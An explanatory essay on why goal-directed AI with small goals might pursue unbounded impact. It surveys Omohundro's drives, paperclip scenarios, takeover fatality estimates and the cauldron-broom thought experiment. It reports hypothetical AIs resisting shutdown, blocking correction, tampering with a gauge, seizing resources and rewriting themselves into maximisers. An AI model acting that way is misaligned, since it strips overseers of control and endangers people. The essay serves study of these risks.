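# Unbounded impact: why goal-directed AI might reshape the world for a small goal, and what would limit it

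## Agents, tools and what "unbounded impact" means

In AI safety, the worry about unbounded impact is that a system acting to bring about an outcome, even a minor one, may find larger and larger interventions useful. This worry applies much more to some kinds of software than to others. A route planner computes a route to an address and displays it, and the driver decides what to do next. By contrast, a system told by its owner to get a parcel to Lisbon might be able to spend money, send messages and keep working for weeks. If the first courier loses the parcel, the system hires another, and if customs holds the parcel, the system writes to customs. Each obstacle gives the system a reason to do more, and the instruction sets no limit on how much.

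The planner may well be the more sophisticated program, but it only displays its results on a screen, while the parcel system acts on its own results.

### The basic terms

A *goal-directed system*, or *agent*, ranks outcomes, chooses actions by their predicted effect on those outcomes, and carries the actions out. The parcel system is an agent, and so is a person who tries a second shop when the first has no milk. A *tool*, such as a pocket calculator, returns a result to a user and takes no further action to bring about an outcome. Words like "goal" and "prefer" describe how a system chooses its actions, not whether it has feelings.

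*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. An office junior who needs a signature for every purchase has much less of it than a colleague with the company card and an absent manager, even if both have the same task. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) allowed that a system able to think only about a restricted set of problems might be feasible. But he thought a general superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would be able to take initiative and make its own plans, and so would be more of an autonomous agent than a "mere tool". Other writers have since proposed deliberately building powerful AI as tools, though the proposal has critics.

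A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A commuter might score getting home by six at 10, getting home by seven at 6, and a night on a station bench at 0. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the express gets her home by six half of the time and otherwise strands her, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The slow bus always gets her home by seven, so it scores 6 and is the better choice. A *maximiser* is a system that picks the action with the highest expected utility it can find. A system can behave this way without storing such numbers anywhere.

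An *instrumental goal* is one that a system pursues because it helps with other goals. Someone who renews her passport only so that she can visit her sister in Canada is pursuing an instrumental goal. Money is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone, whatever they plan to do with it.

*Impact* is the difference a system's action makes to the world, compared with a stated *baseline*, the state or course of events used for comparison. A gardener who waters her lawn an hour before a downpour has almost no impact on it if the baseline is what would have happened had she stayed indoors. Her impact looks large if the baseline is the dry lawn of that morning, because the comparison then includes the rain's effect as well as hers. A *side effect* is impact that is not part of the task, such as her hose flooding the neighbour's cellar.

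### Four things "bounded" can mean

An obvious way to limit a system's impact is to give it a "bounded" goal. But "bounded" can refer to at least four properties, which are easy to confuse.

Even if a utility function has an upper bound, an agent maximising it may have reason to keep acquiring more without limit. Suppose a stamp-collecting system has the utility function n/(n + 1), where n is the number of stamps it owns. Nine stamps score 0.9, ninety-nine score 0.99 and 999 score 0.999. Each extra stamp raises the score, which never reaches 1, so a maximiser with no other concern keeps collecting. If the designer also subtracts a fixed penalty for every stamp, the system eventually stops collecting, but because of the penalty rather than the upper bound.

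A goal can limit where and when success counts without limiting where the causes of success lie or what else those causes do. Suppose a system's goal is to keep a cricket pitch dry on Saturday afternoon. The rain that threatens the pitch comes from somewhere else, so if the system could seed clouds, it would have reason to do so fifty miles upwind on Friday night, and farmers there would get heavy rain they had not planned for.

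Designers can also limit the effort a system puts into a goal, but a small effort can have a large effect when the surroundings supply the energy or leverage, as when a dropped match sets dry grass on fire. Suppose a system has to free some space on a company server and may use only ten seconds of computing and issue one command. The first workable plan it finds may be to delete the shared archive, which would take hardly any effort and erase ten years of records.

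Lastly, the effects on the world can be limited, which is usually what people want when they ask for a bounded goal. The examples of the stamps, the cricket pitch and the server show that an AI can have large effects even when its utility function is capped, its goal is local or its effort is small. Any of these limits might still make large effects less likely in a particular design, but none of them rules such effects out.

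Effects can also be small when the goal is limitless. A man who wants to own every stamp on Earth but has only forty pounds a month to spend will have little effect on other collectors. A goal is unbounded when the goal itself sets no limit on how much impact its pursuit could usefully have. The system's budget, its competence, people who object and, ultimately, physics still limit its impact. "Unbounded impact" therefore means that if these other limits loosen, the goal will not limit the system's impact. It does not mean infinite impact, and a weak system with an unbounded goal may never do anything remarkable.

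### The physical ceiling

The distance to the last of those limits depends on cosmology. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates the size of what he calls the affectable universe, the region that events on Earth today could ever influence. Nothing travels faster than light, and the expansion of space between groups of galaxies is accelerating, so a light signal that leaves Earth now can only reach galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the observable total. About three galaxies a year pass out of reach, and in about 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, will still be reachable.

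Spacecraft are slower than light. According to Ord, a craft that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of the distance light can travel, so at half the speed of light the reachable radius halves and the volume falls to an eighth.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out in detail one way a civilisation could reach other galaxies. The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, but its calculation applies to anything that might try to use distant resources. In the scheme, a civilisation takes the planet Mercury apart and turns the material into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. It then uses the energy to launch small self-copying probes directly at every galaxy within range. A probe that arrives lands on a planet or asteroid, builds what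 it needs from local material and sends further probes to the other stars of its new galaxy. The reach depends on the launch speed, which depends on the kind of rocket the probe carries for braking at the far end. The table gives the paper's figures, with distances converted to light years.

| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Farthest reach | Galaxies within reach | Launch energy, as running time of the swarm |
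|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | about 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | about 2.3 hours |

At 99% of light speed, the table's count of reachable galaxies is about a fifth of Ord's 20 billion, lower than the speed alone would suggest. Two choices account for the gap. First, Armstrong and Sandberg let their probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies around it. Ord assumes a constant speed, which requires fresh thrust along the way, and he estimates that coasting instead would reduce the distance by up to half. Second, Armstrong and Sandberg counted "bright" galaxies and assumed about 170 billion of them in the observable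 universe, while Ord's figures imply more than 400 billion galaxies.

Nobody can build any of this today, and the numbers rest on two broad assumptions about technology. One is that people can eventually make anything that happens in nature happen under their own control. Living cells copy themselves, so machines that do so should be possible. The other is that people can automate any task they can perform. On these assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence to be plausibly available within the next few millennia. Dismantling Mercury would then take 31 years, because each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next.

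The most delicate assumption is the weight of the replicator, the part of the probe that has to survive the trip and copy itself. They settle on 30 grams, including the computer and manipulator arms, partly because an acorn can weigh a gram and still grow into an oak. At their upper limit of 500 tons, the time for the fusion design rises from six hours to 11,400 years, which is still short by astronomical standards but makes the project a different sort of undertaking. They also concede that their claim to be cautious is weakest for the fission design, because any loss of efficiency there sharply reduces the braking power.

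Ord's ceiling assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he warns that this is not settled science. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a newer model of intergalactic expansion by the astronomer David Kipping, who found the 2013 treatment overcomplicated. Kipping models the expansion as a spreading spherical front without tying it to a specific mechanism, arguing that assumptions about "advanced" behaviour often age poorly.

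The exact number of galaxies matters little to the question of impact. Physics permits impact on any scale from one courier's van to several billion galaxies, so if a system's goal set no limit, the limit would have to come from its more immediate circumstances. The launch energies also matter for proposals to limit a system's effort. If the assumptions hold, an amount of energy that a star-spanning civilisation would scarcely notice is enough to start a process that reaches a large part of the affectable universe. A cap on effort would have to be very tight to rule that out.

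### From the chess robot to the paperclips

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known early argument that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful, in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). The version printed in conference proceedings in February 2008 (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. Unless its builders take special precautions, Omohundro claims, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

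He set out the reasoning in a short talk in March 2008, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A robot built to play chess can't play while it is off, so any action that leads to shutdown scores very low. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, so acquiring more of them scores well. If the robot's goals were changed, it would spend its future on something other than chess, so it has reason to protect its current goals. Survival, acquiring resources and protecting its goals are all instrumental goals in the sense above. Like the traveller with her passport, the robot doesn't value survival or resources for their own sake.

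Omohundro also argued that such systems should come to resemble maximisers. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive round in circles, burning fuel, and never be better off by its own standards. A system that can inspect and modify itself has an incentive to remove such flaws, and he held that this process ends in an agent that maximises expected utility. He doubted that barriers to self-modification would be enough to prevent this, because if self-modification serves the system's goal, a barrier is one more problem for the system to solve.

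*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of options its designers gave it to search. Hiding the off switch is not a chess move, so the program will never consider it, however much computing power it has. This is surely right about ordinary chess programs. But Omohundro's robot, by his definition, chooses among actions in the world, which can include hiding the off switch. The objection is best taken as a warning against attributing drives to every program that has an objective. It has much less force against the parcel system, whose options include payments and messages to anyone with an address.

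In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and thought they needed a firmer basis.

The most famous illustration predates the chess robot. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that its top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. This AI converts the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted to know the answer. The idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

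The paperclip and Riemann hypothesis stories are usually told together, but they pose different problems. A system built to make as many paperclips as possible can always make another, so the size of the disaster follows fairly directly from the goal. The Riemann hypothesis is a single question that a proof or a counterexample would settle. A program that searched for a proof on the computer it already had would be a tool, and would stop when it found one or ran out of time. Bostrom's system has a task no more ambitious than this, but it treats the rest of the solar system as a means of getting the answer.

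## How a small preference can lead to a very large effect

Bostrom's second AI takes over the solar system to settle one question in mathematics. An even smaller preference makes the reasoning behind such stories easier to check. Suppose a system cares, very slightly, whether a certain stone on a distant moon stays in one piece. The argument that it might do something enormous about the stone has five premises:

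1. The system ranks outcomes, and its ranking depends partly on the stone.
2. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
3. Some plan that uses more resources would improve the stone's prospects.
4. Nothing else the system values counts against the plan enough to outweigh that improvement.
5. The system can carry out the plan.

If all five premises are true, the system carries out the plan, or another that it ranks higher. This holds for a plan of any size. A larger plan might then make the stone a little safer, and if premises 3, 4 and 5 hold for that plan too, the system moves on to it. The growth stops when a premise fails.

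The first premise only sets up the case, and whether real systems have such preferences is a separate question. The second is an idealisation, since no real system can compare every possible action. The third is true of almost any physical object. A meteorite might hit the stone, or a visiting geologist might break it with a hammer, so a few sensors would make it slightly safer and a fleet of interceptors slightly safer still. For distant moons, the fifth is false of every system today, though better technology could make it true.

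The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because it is a claim about everything else the system values. People often satisfy something like the other four. For example, a man might want more light in his kitchen. He owns a saw, and cutting down his neighbour's plum tree at night would certainly brighten the room. He leaves the tree alone because he likes his neighbour and would rather sleep, and either reason easily outweighs his wish for more light. The fourth premise holds only if a system has no such competing reasons, or if they are too weak to matter.

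### Why a small weight does not help

The weight a system gives the stone matters only relative to the weight it gives other things. If plan A has a higher expected utility than plan B, multiplying both numbers by a billionth, or by any other positive constant, doesn't change that. Similarly, a teacher who marks essays out of 1,000 instead of 10 puts the same pupils in the same order. A system that cares about nothing but the stone therefore behaves the same way whether the stone's weight is a billionth or a million.

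Suppose, then, that the system has a job, which is to get a company's accounts right, and that its utility function is

U = task + 0.000000001 × stone

where *task* is 1 if the accounts are right and 0 if they are not, and *stone* is 1 if the stone is still intact in a thousand years and 0 if it is not. Without a guard the stone has a 0.90 chance of surviving, and with one it has a 0.99 chance. Once the accounts are finished and nothing can undo them, the two options compare like this:

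- Leave the stone alone: 1 + 0.000000001 × 0.90
- Guard the stone: 1 + 0.000000001 × 0.99

Guarding scores higher by only 9 × 10⁻¹¹, or 0.00000000009, but that is enough for a maximiser to choose it. The calculation also leaves out the resources the guard uses, so the result is the same whether the guard is one small robot or ten thousand satellites built from a nearby moon.

Now suppose that the accounts are still open, and that starting to guard the stone early would add a one-in-a-million risk of getting them wrong. That risk would lower expected utility by 10⁻⁶, while guarding the stone would raise it by the same 9 × 10⁻¹¹ as before. The loss is about 11,000 times the gain, so the system leaves the stone unguarded. It would guard the stone only if the added risk were below about one in eleven billion.

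A small preference determines what an agent does only when its stronger preferences don't favor any option. People care at least a little about so many things that most large projects would affect something that matters more to them than the small preference behind the project. But if a system's only strong preference is about a set of accounts, then once the accounts are finished, a small preference can determine what it does with nearly everything else in the world.

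A real system might not detect such a small difference. If it stored utilities in the common 32-bit number format, it would round both options to exactly 1. If it estimated them from experience, an error of 1% would be about a hundred million times larger than the difference. These errors would make the choice arbitrary, but they wouldn't reliably make the system leave the moon alone. A system could also recognize that the accounts come out the same either way and compare only the stone, where the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 is easy to detect.

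### The same condition in a formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model to put Omohundro's arguments on a firmer basis, and it expresses premise 4 as an inequality. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and the system's utility is the sum of how well each region ends up. The regions affect each other only through resources, which the system can gather in one region and spend in another.

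Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a system whose utility does not depend on what happens in a particular region. They prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from that region if gathering them yields at least as many resources as it uses, and if they would allow a better result elsewhere than the system could achieve without them. Their next theorem covers a region that does affect the system's utility. If Δ is the largest difference that anything in the region could make to that utility, and the resources would add more than Δ elsewhere, every optimal strategy still takes them.

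They illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells set to 0 or 1. The system values 1s, but more in some regions than in others. It can burn a cell, which permanently ruins the cell and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip a cell elsewhere. Suppose a 1 is worth 3 in the north and 1 in the south. If there is no other fuel, the system burns a 1 in the south to turn a northern 0 into a 1, for a net gain of 2. If the south also had a 0 to burn, the system would burn that and keep the 1.

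Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that anyone who finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious will find the theorems trivial, and that a result about perfect maximisers may have little bearing on which plans a real, limited algorithm would find. A more important limitation for premise 4 is that, in their model, the utility of a whole history depends only on the final state of the regions. The system can't dislike taking things or working hard, except for how these affect that final state. The model therefore leaves out some of the preferences most likely to make premise 4 false.

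### One open-ended preference among many

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a system with a complicated mix of preferences would be no safer than one obsessed with a stone. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but few people keep a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters at home. The desire for oxygen is a *satiable preference*, meaning that limited resources can satisfy it fully. The desire to make the world better is an *open-ended preference*, because more resources could always serve it a little better. Someone who has both desires has open-ended preferences overall. Adding more satiable preferences doesn't change this, because once they are satisfied, only the open-ended preference affects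 how the remaining resources are used.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how a preference that looks as if it can be fully satisfied can turn out not to be. A system that is never certain it has succeeded can use more resources to become slightly more certain. A system that wants to keep something safe forever has reason to prepare for aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Both points apply to the stone, and Yudkowsky and Soares also apply them to a system that only wants a particular car to be red.

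This is right as a claim about sums. But they also say that a single unsatisfied preference is enough to make an AI want the rest of the universe's resources, which doesn't follow from the sum alone.

For one thing, pursuing the open-ended preference must not endanger what the system already has. A system might have ten strong preferences, all satisfied, and a weak open-ended one that would benefit if the system seized the world's power stations. If the attempt failed, its operators might shut it down or take away everything it already had. The calculation is the same as for the unfinished accounts. If the open-ended preference had the same weight as the stone, a one-in-a-million chance of failure could be enough to deter the system. Yudkowsky and Soares have superintelligence in mind, and the argument holds for a system so powerful that it runs practically no risk, but it is much weaker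 for a system that might lose.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that it is quite plausible that AI systems' unintended motivations will take few resources to satisfy. The most notable candidate is some forms of reward-seeking. It recommends that developers consider satisfying such preferences, as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and the policy doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious. An AI whose preferences of this kind are already met by people has something to lose by turning against them. But any open-ended preference would remain unsatisfied, so the policy's value depends on how strong that preference is and how risky it would be for the AI to act on it.

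### A dislike of disturbance, and a cost on effort

The argument also requires that the system have no preference against the plan. Suppose the accounting system also loses 10⁻¹⁰ of utility if it disturbs the moon. Guarding the stone gains slightly less, 9 × 10⁻¹¹, so the system leaves the moon alone. A preference as weak as the one for the stone is enough to block the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be fully satisfied. That is true, but messier goals also make it more likely that some preference counts against any given plan.

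But the system needs to find only one large plan that nothing counts against, so the opposing preferences have to cover all of them. If it dislikes disturbing the moon's surface, it can station its guards in orbit. If it dislikes going near the moon at all, it can deflect meteorites from farther out. A dislike broad enough to rule out all such plans would have to be about disturbing anything anywhere, and its exact wording would matter. A preference that the moon *remain* undisturbed, like the earlier preference about the stone, gives the system another reason to post guards, since they would keep everyone else away. A preference about the disturbance the system itself causes would stop it.

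A penalty on effort looks more promising, because large plans usually take a lot of work whatever they affect. Suppose each hour of work lowers the system's utility by 10⁻¹². If guarding the stone takes 1,000 hours, the penalty is 10⁻⁹, eleven times the gain, so the system doesn't do it. It would guard the stone only if the job took less than 90 hours.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two replies in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. The first is that a more capable system gets more done with the same effort. If better machinery cut the job to ten hours, the effort penalty would fall to 10⁻¹¹ and the system would build the guard, though it would be as lazy as before. The second is that a very lazy person might gladly create a hard-working servant. If a tireless robot takes ten hours to build and then does everything else unaided, the system spends ten hours of effort and gets the benefit of thousands.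 In *Can we just make it lazy?* they add that such a system wouldn't mind curing itself of its laziness if that took little enough effort.

Both replies depend on how the cost measures effort. If it covered all the energy used by anything the system had started, it would include the servant's hours and the better machinery's fuel. A cost like that could block a large plan however capable the system became. But someone would still have to specify what counts as started by the system. They would also have to set the cost high enough to exceed the benefit of every large plan the system might think of, but low enough that the system would still finish the accounts.

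Their deeper doubt is whether training could produce lasting laziness at all. They think planning that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. The lazy man and his servant are, they say, a simplified illustration of this. They present the claim as a recurring lesson of the research so far, not as the result of any one study, which makes it difficult to check.

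Even a developer who managed to build in a reliable penalty on effort would face commercial pressure from customers to remove it. In July 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) described the apparent laziness of some AI agents as a problem for the companies betting on them. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also from the book's supplement, notes that when earlier models acted a bit lazy, the laboratories retrained them to push harder.

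### Would slight care for humans be enough?

More hopefully, if a tiny preference about a stone can lead to the launch of a fleet of satellites, a tiny preference for human survival might lead a very powerful AI to leave people alone.

The best-known exchange on this began with Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argues that an AI completely indifferent to people could use the biosphere for energy. A common reply is that the sun and the asteroids offer far more. Soares answers that the AI could use all of them, so it would have reason to use the biosphere as long as that yields more energy than it takes to collect. He recalls an old calculation that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The formal paper's figures agree, at roughly 10⁸ joules against 10⁷. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its light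 would freeze the Earth even if it didn't burn the biosphere. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which would give the first a reason to stop them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the situation of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. Other people want land and timber, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest while keeping what they already have.

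Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought the argument needed numbers. In the first comment under Soares's post, he guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. Nearly all of that gain would come from avoiding delay, because an AI that kept the Earth livable would have to expand its industry more carefully. He thought this would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. By Ord's figures, about three of the 20 billion galaxies within reach become unreachable each year, so a month's delay would lose the AI roughly a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 80 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

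Christiano argued that with so few resources at stake, even tiny preferences about people, for or against, would outweigh the incidental gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods whose existence they seriously doubt. He suspected that most minds have messy preferences, and that there are many ways to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created you. He could see putting the chance of such care as low as 50%, but not 10%.

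He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, but thought other causes were more likely than pure indifference. AI systems at war with each other might need to grab resources quickly, because a head start of a few days could decide who wins, even though it is worth almost nothing to a whole civilisation. A weaker AI might find killing people the easiest way to take over or stay in power. Or an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth itself into a data centre. In the first two cases, sparing people could make the AI lose, which would matter far more to it than giving up a billionth of its resources.

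Soares replied that he had meant to deal only with complete indifference and hadn't thought much about the rest. He didn't expect long wars between AI systems, because he thought one might win quickly. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. But he expected such an AI to build an optimised facsimile of humanity, which he didn't count as letting anyone live.

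Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that sparing people would take very little of the AI's resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, he estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, and that keeping them only as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth. He thought it 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to do one or the other. It might care a little about people itself, or another party, such as an alien civilisation it meets later, might give it an incentive to spare them.

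Greenblatt put the chance that such a small motive wouldn't be enough at perhaps 20%. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, be racing against rivals, or never get round to it. Human organisations, he points out, are terrible at acting on very minor priorities that are unrelated to their main work, even when these need very few resources. He estimated that if a takeover happened, the expected death toll from all causes, including the takeover itself, would be about half of all people, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. In a later comment he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to perhaps 35%. These figures come from multiplying one person's guesses, and they are most useful for showing which guess affects the result most.

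### A small weight and a small price

Much of this dispute depends on what "caring a little" means. A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that if he valued peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, he would buy only peaches, not spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cares a little about preserving Earth may still choose not to if it would have to give up a galaxy that it could turn into whatever it likes best.

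Writing the preference as a formula shows the difference. Let G be the number of galaxies the AI devotes to its main goal, and let it add a weight w to its utility if people survive. Suppose it can reach 20 billion galaxies and must give up a billionth of them, or 20, to spare humanity. In the first row below, every galaxy adds the same utility. In the second, utility rises with the logarithm of G, so each additional galaxy adds less than the one before.

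| AI's utility | Utility lost by sparing people | Result if w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| G + w | 20 | People die |
| ln G + w | about 0.000000001 | People survive |

The weight is the same in both rows, but in the first it would have to be over 20,000 times larger for the AI to save anyone, and in the second it is a million times larger than it needs to be. A small weight in a sum therefore doesn't by itself make an AI willing to make a small sacrifice. That also depends on how much the AI values the last few galaxies it would give up.

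Greenblatt replied that he had meant an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how much they could achieve. He called the attitude to apples a "slight preference" instead. He accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare the people using some of it. But he found the kind of caring he had meant fairly natural. He thought even relatively utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A commenter replied that this was a poor fit for generic agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results.

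The formula also affects what happens to the stone. The system guarded the stone with satellites because it had finished the accounts and had no better use for the metal. If its main goal had been to make paperclips, with each one worth as much as the last, it would have used all the metal for paperclips and left none for guarding the stone. Similarly, slight care for humans is most likely to make a difference in an AI whose other preferences can be fully satisfied, or at least bring diminishing returns, and least likely to in one with a strong, open-ended goal like making paperclips.

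Yudkowsky and Soares also warn, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that an AI might be willing to give up some resources but care about the wrong thing. They argue that values partly resembling human ones are not the same as full human values with a low weight. Human conservationists want to preserve nature, but given the power, many of them would get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that is fond of people might likewise want to change some things about them. Suppose it devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wishes for the end of humanity, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever. It might decide that nematode worms count as people and build them a paradise. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and doubt that events would even get this far.

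The list shows many ways that slight care could go wrong, but the number of ways doesn't determine how often it would, because some possibilities may be much more likely than others. Greenblatt asked readers to imagine that humans came across aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet and did not want anyone to replace them with computers. He thought humans would not do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death, and he thinks an AI is reasonably likely to pick up respect for the wishes of beings who already exist. Critics under the post replied that he was generalising from one example. That is a fair objection, but the lack of examples also makes it hard to be confident that such respect is rare.

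If a small preference can have a very large effect, so can one that people wouldn't welcome. The reader with the peaches asked why an AI acting on small motives would preserve the Earth rather than remake it to be more beautiful or free of cancer, with nobody left alive in either case. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that an AI would actively want to kill people or do something equivalent. He put the chance that such a motive would cause many deaths at about 8%, and extinction at about 4%.

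## Why a limited goal does not guarantee a limited effect

The examples of paperclip factories and guarded moons involve goals that extend over light years or millennia. It seems safer to give a system a small job with an obvious end, such as filling a pot with water. In his 2017 talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined this idea using a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods.

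### The cauldron

Soares imagines that Mickey gives the broom a utility function of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom considers its available actions, estimates the expected utility of each, and takes one with a high estimate. It gets no extra utility for filling a second cauldron or for each bucket it pours.

With only these two values, the broom's expected utility is the probability that the cauldron is full. A broom that is 99.9% sure scores 0.999. If one more bucket would make it 99.99% sure, the bucket adds 0.0009, and the utility function includes no penalty for pouring it. The next step, to 99.999%, adds 0.00009. All the gains beyond 0.999 add up to no more than 0.001, but the broom always has something left to gain.

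Soares based his talk on Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier MIRI talk, *AI Alignment*, which makes the same point about effort. Yudkowsky suggests that a robot with galactic-scale technology might dump enormous volumes of water on the cauldron to very slightly increase the chance that it is full.

Soares suggests that the broom might still be unsure whether the cauldron has a leak, or whether "full" requires water slightly above the brim. Other doubts are easy to think of, and a maximiser may have reason to go well beyond the sensible response to each.

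| Possible doubt | Modest response | Larger response |
|---|---|---|
| The cauldron may leak | Check the floor for drips | Pour continuously, and divert a stream so that the water never runs out |
| The broom may be misjudging the water level | Dip a stick in | Build dozens of instruments, and guard them |
| "Full" may mean above the brim | Ask Mickey | Keep the cauldron overflowing |
| Someone may empty it later | Put a lid on | Lock everyone out, and make more brooms in case this one breaks |

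In the film, the brooms multiply. Yudkowsky points out that an agent could make extra brooms without any instinct to survive or reproduce, because each one makes the cauldron a little more likely to be full. For the same reason, the broom may try to stop Mickey from suspending it.

A more careful definition can remove some of these doubts. If Mickey defines "full" as a reading of ten litres on a particular gauge, the broom no longer has to judge whether the water has reached the brim. But pressing down on the gauge would then satisfy the goal as well as adding water would, and the broom would have a reason to keep anyone who might correct the gauge away from it.

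The broom might also stop because it is clumsy. If each trip across the workshop has a one-in-10,000 chance of knocking over the cauldron, and another bucket would reduce the risk from leaks by only one in 100,000, the broom does better by stopping. A broom that could add water without that risk would continue.

Soares also writes out part of Mickey's real utility function. A full cauldron still scores 1 and a funny result adds 0.2, but a flooded workshop scores −10 and a death scores −1,000,000. With these terms, a bucket that adds 0.0009 is no longer worth pouring if it raises the chance of a flood by more than nine in 100,000. The same benefit cannot justify any plan that adds more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. The broom would be quite cautious, even though nothing limits its effort.

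The list is hard to complete, and Soares ends it with "a whole lot more". He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system optimising a few variables will often set the others to extreme values. If Mickey lists floods and deaths but leaves out the village's drinking water, the broom may use all of it.

Soares adds that a system with a small overall goal can contain a component with an open-ended one. For example, a large system might include a component that optimises memory use. If that component is itself a resourceful maximiser, it may not matter how safe the overall goal is.

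### Caps and thresholds

The cauldron's utility already has a cap of 1, and the broom keeps working to get closer to it. The same thing happens with a goal that involves counting. Suppose a system scores one point for each working paperclip, up to nine, and one clip in a hundred is faulty. Its expected score is 8.91 if it makes nine clips, 8.9956 if it makes ten, and 8.999995 if it makes twelve. The cap removes the reason to make large numbers of clips for their own sake, but the system still has a reason to make spares and recount them.

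A threshold can permit extreme plans even when it doesn't require them. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough. If Mickey sets the threshold at 0.99, pouring in a few buckets and taking a look may be enough, but a plan to divert the river also passes. What the satisficer does depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. If Mickey sets the threshold at 0.9999999 to be safe, perhaps only extreme plans will pass.

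Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one, so the change gives an expected utility at least as high as remaining a satisficer. If the satisficer's job is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the rewrite is easier than doing the job directly. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless designers can reliably ban such tricks.

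A reader asked why a system that had already reached its threshold would bother. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would itself meet the requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not. Another commenter gave an example in which it would not. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that she will accept the nine, because nine is enough for her. Before the toss, then, her options compare like this:

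- Stay a satisficer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5
- Become a maximiser: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Only becoming a maximiser reaches nine, so she rewrites herself.

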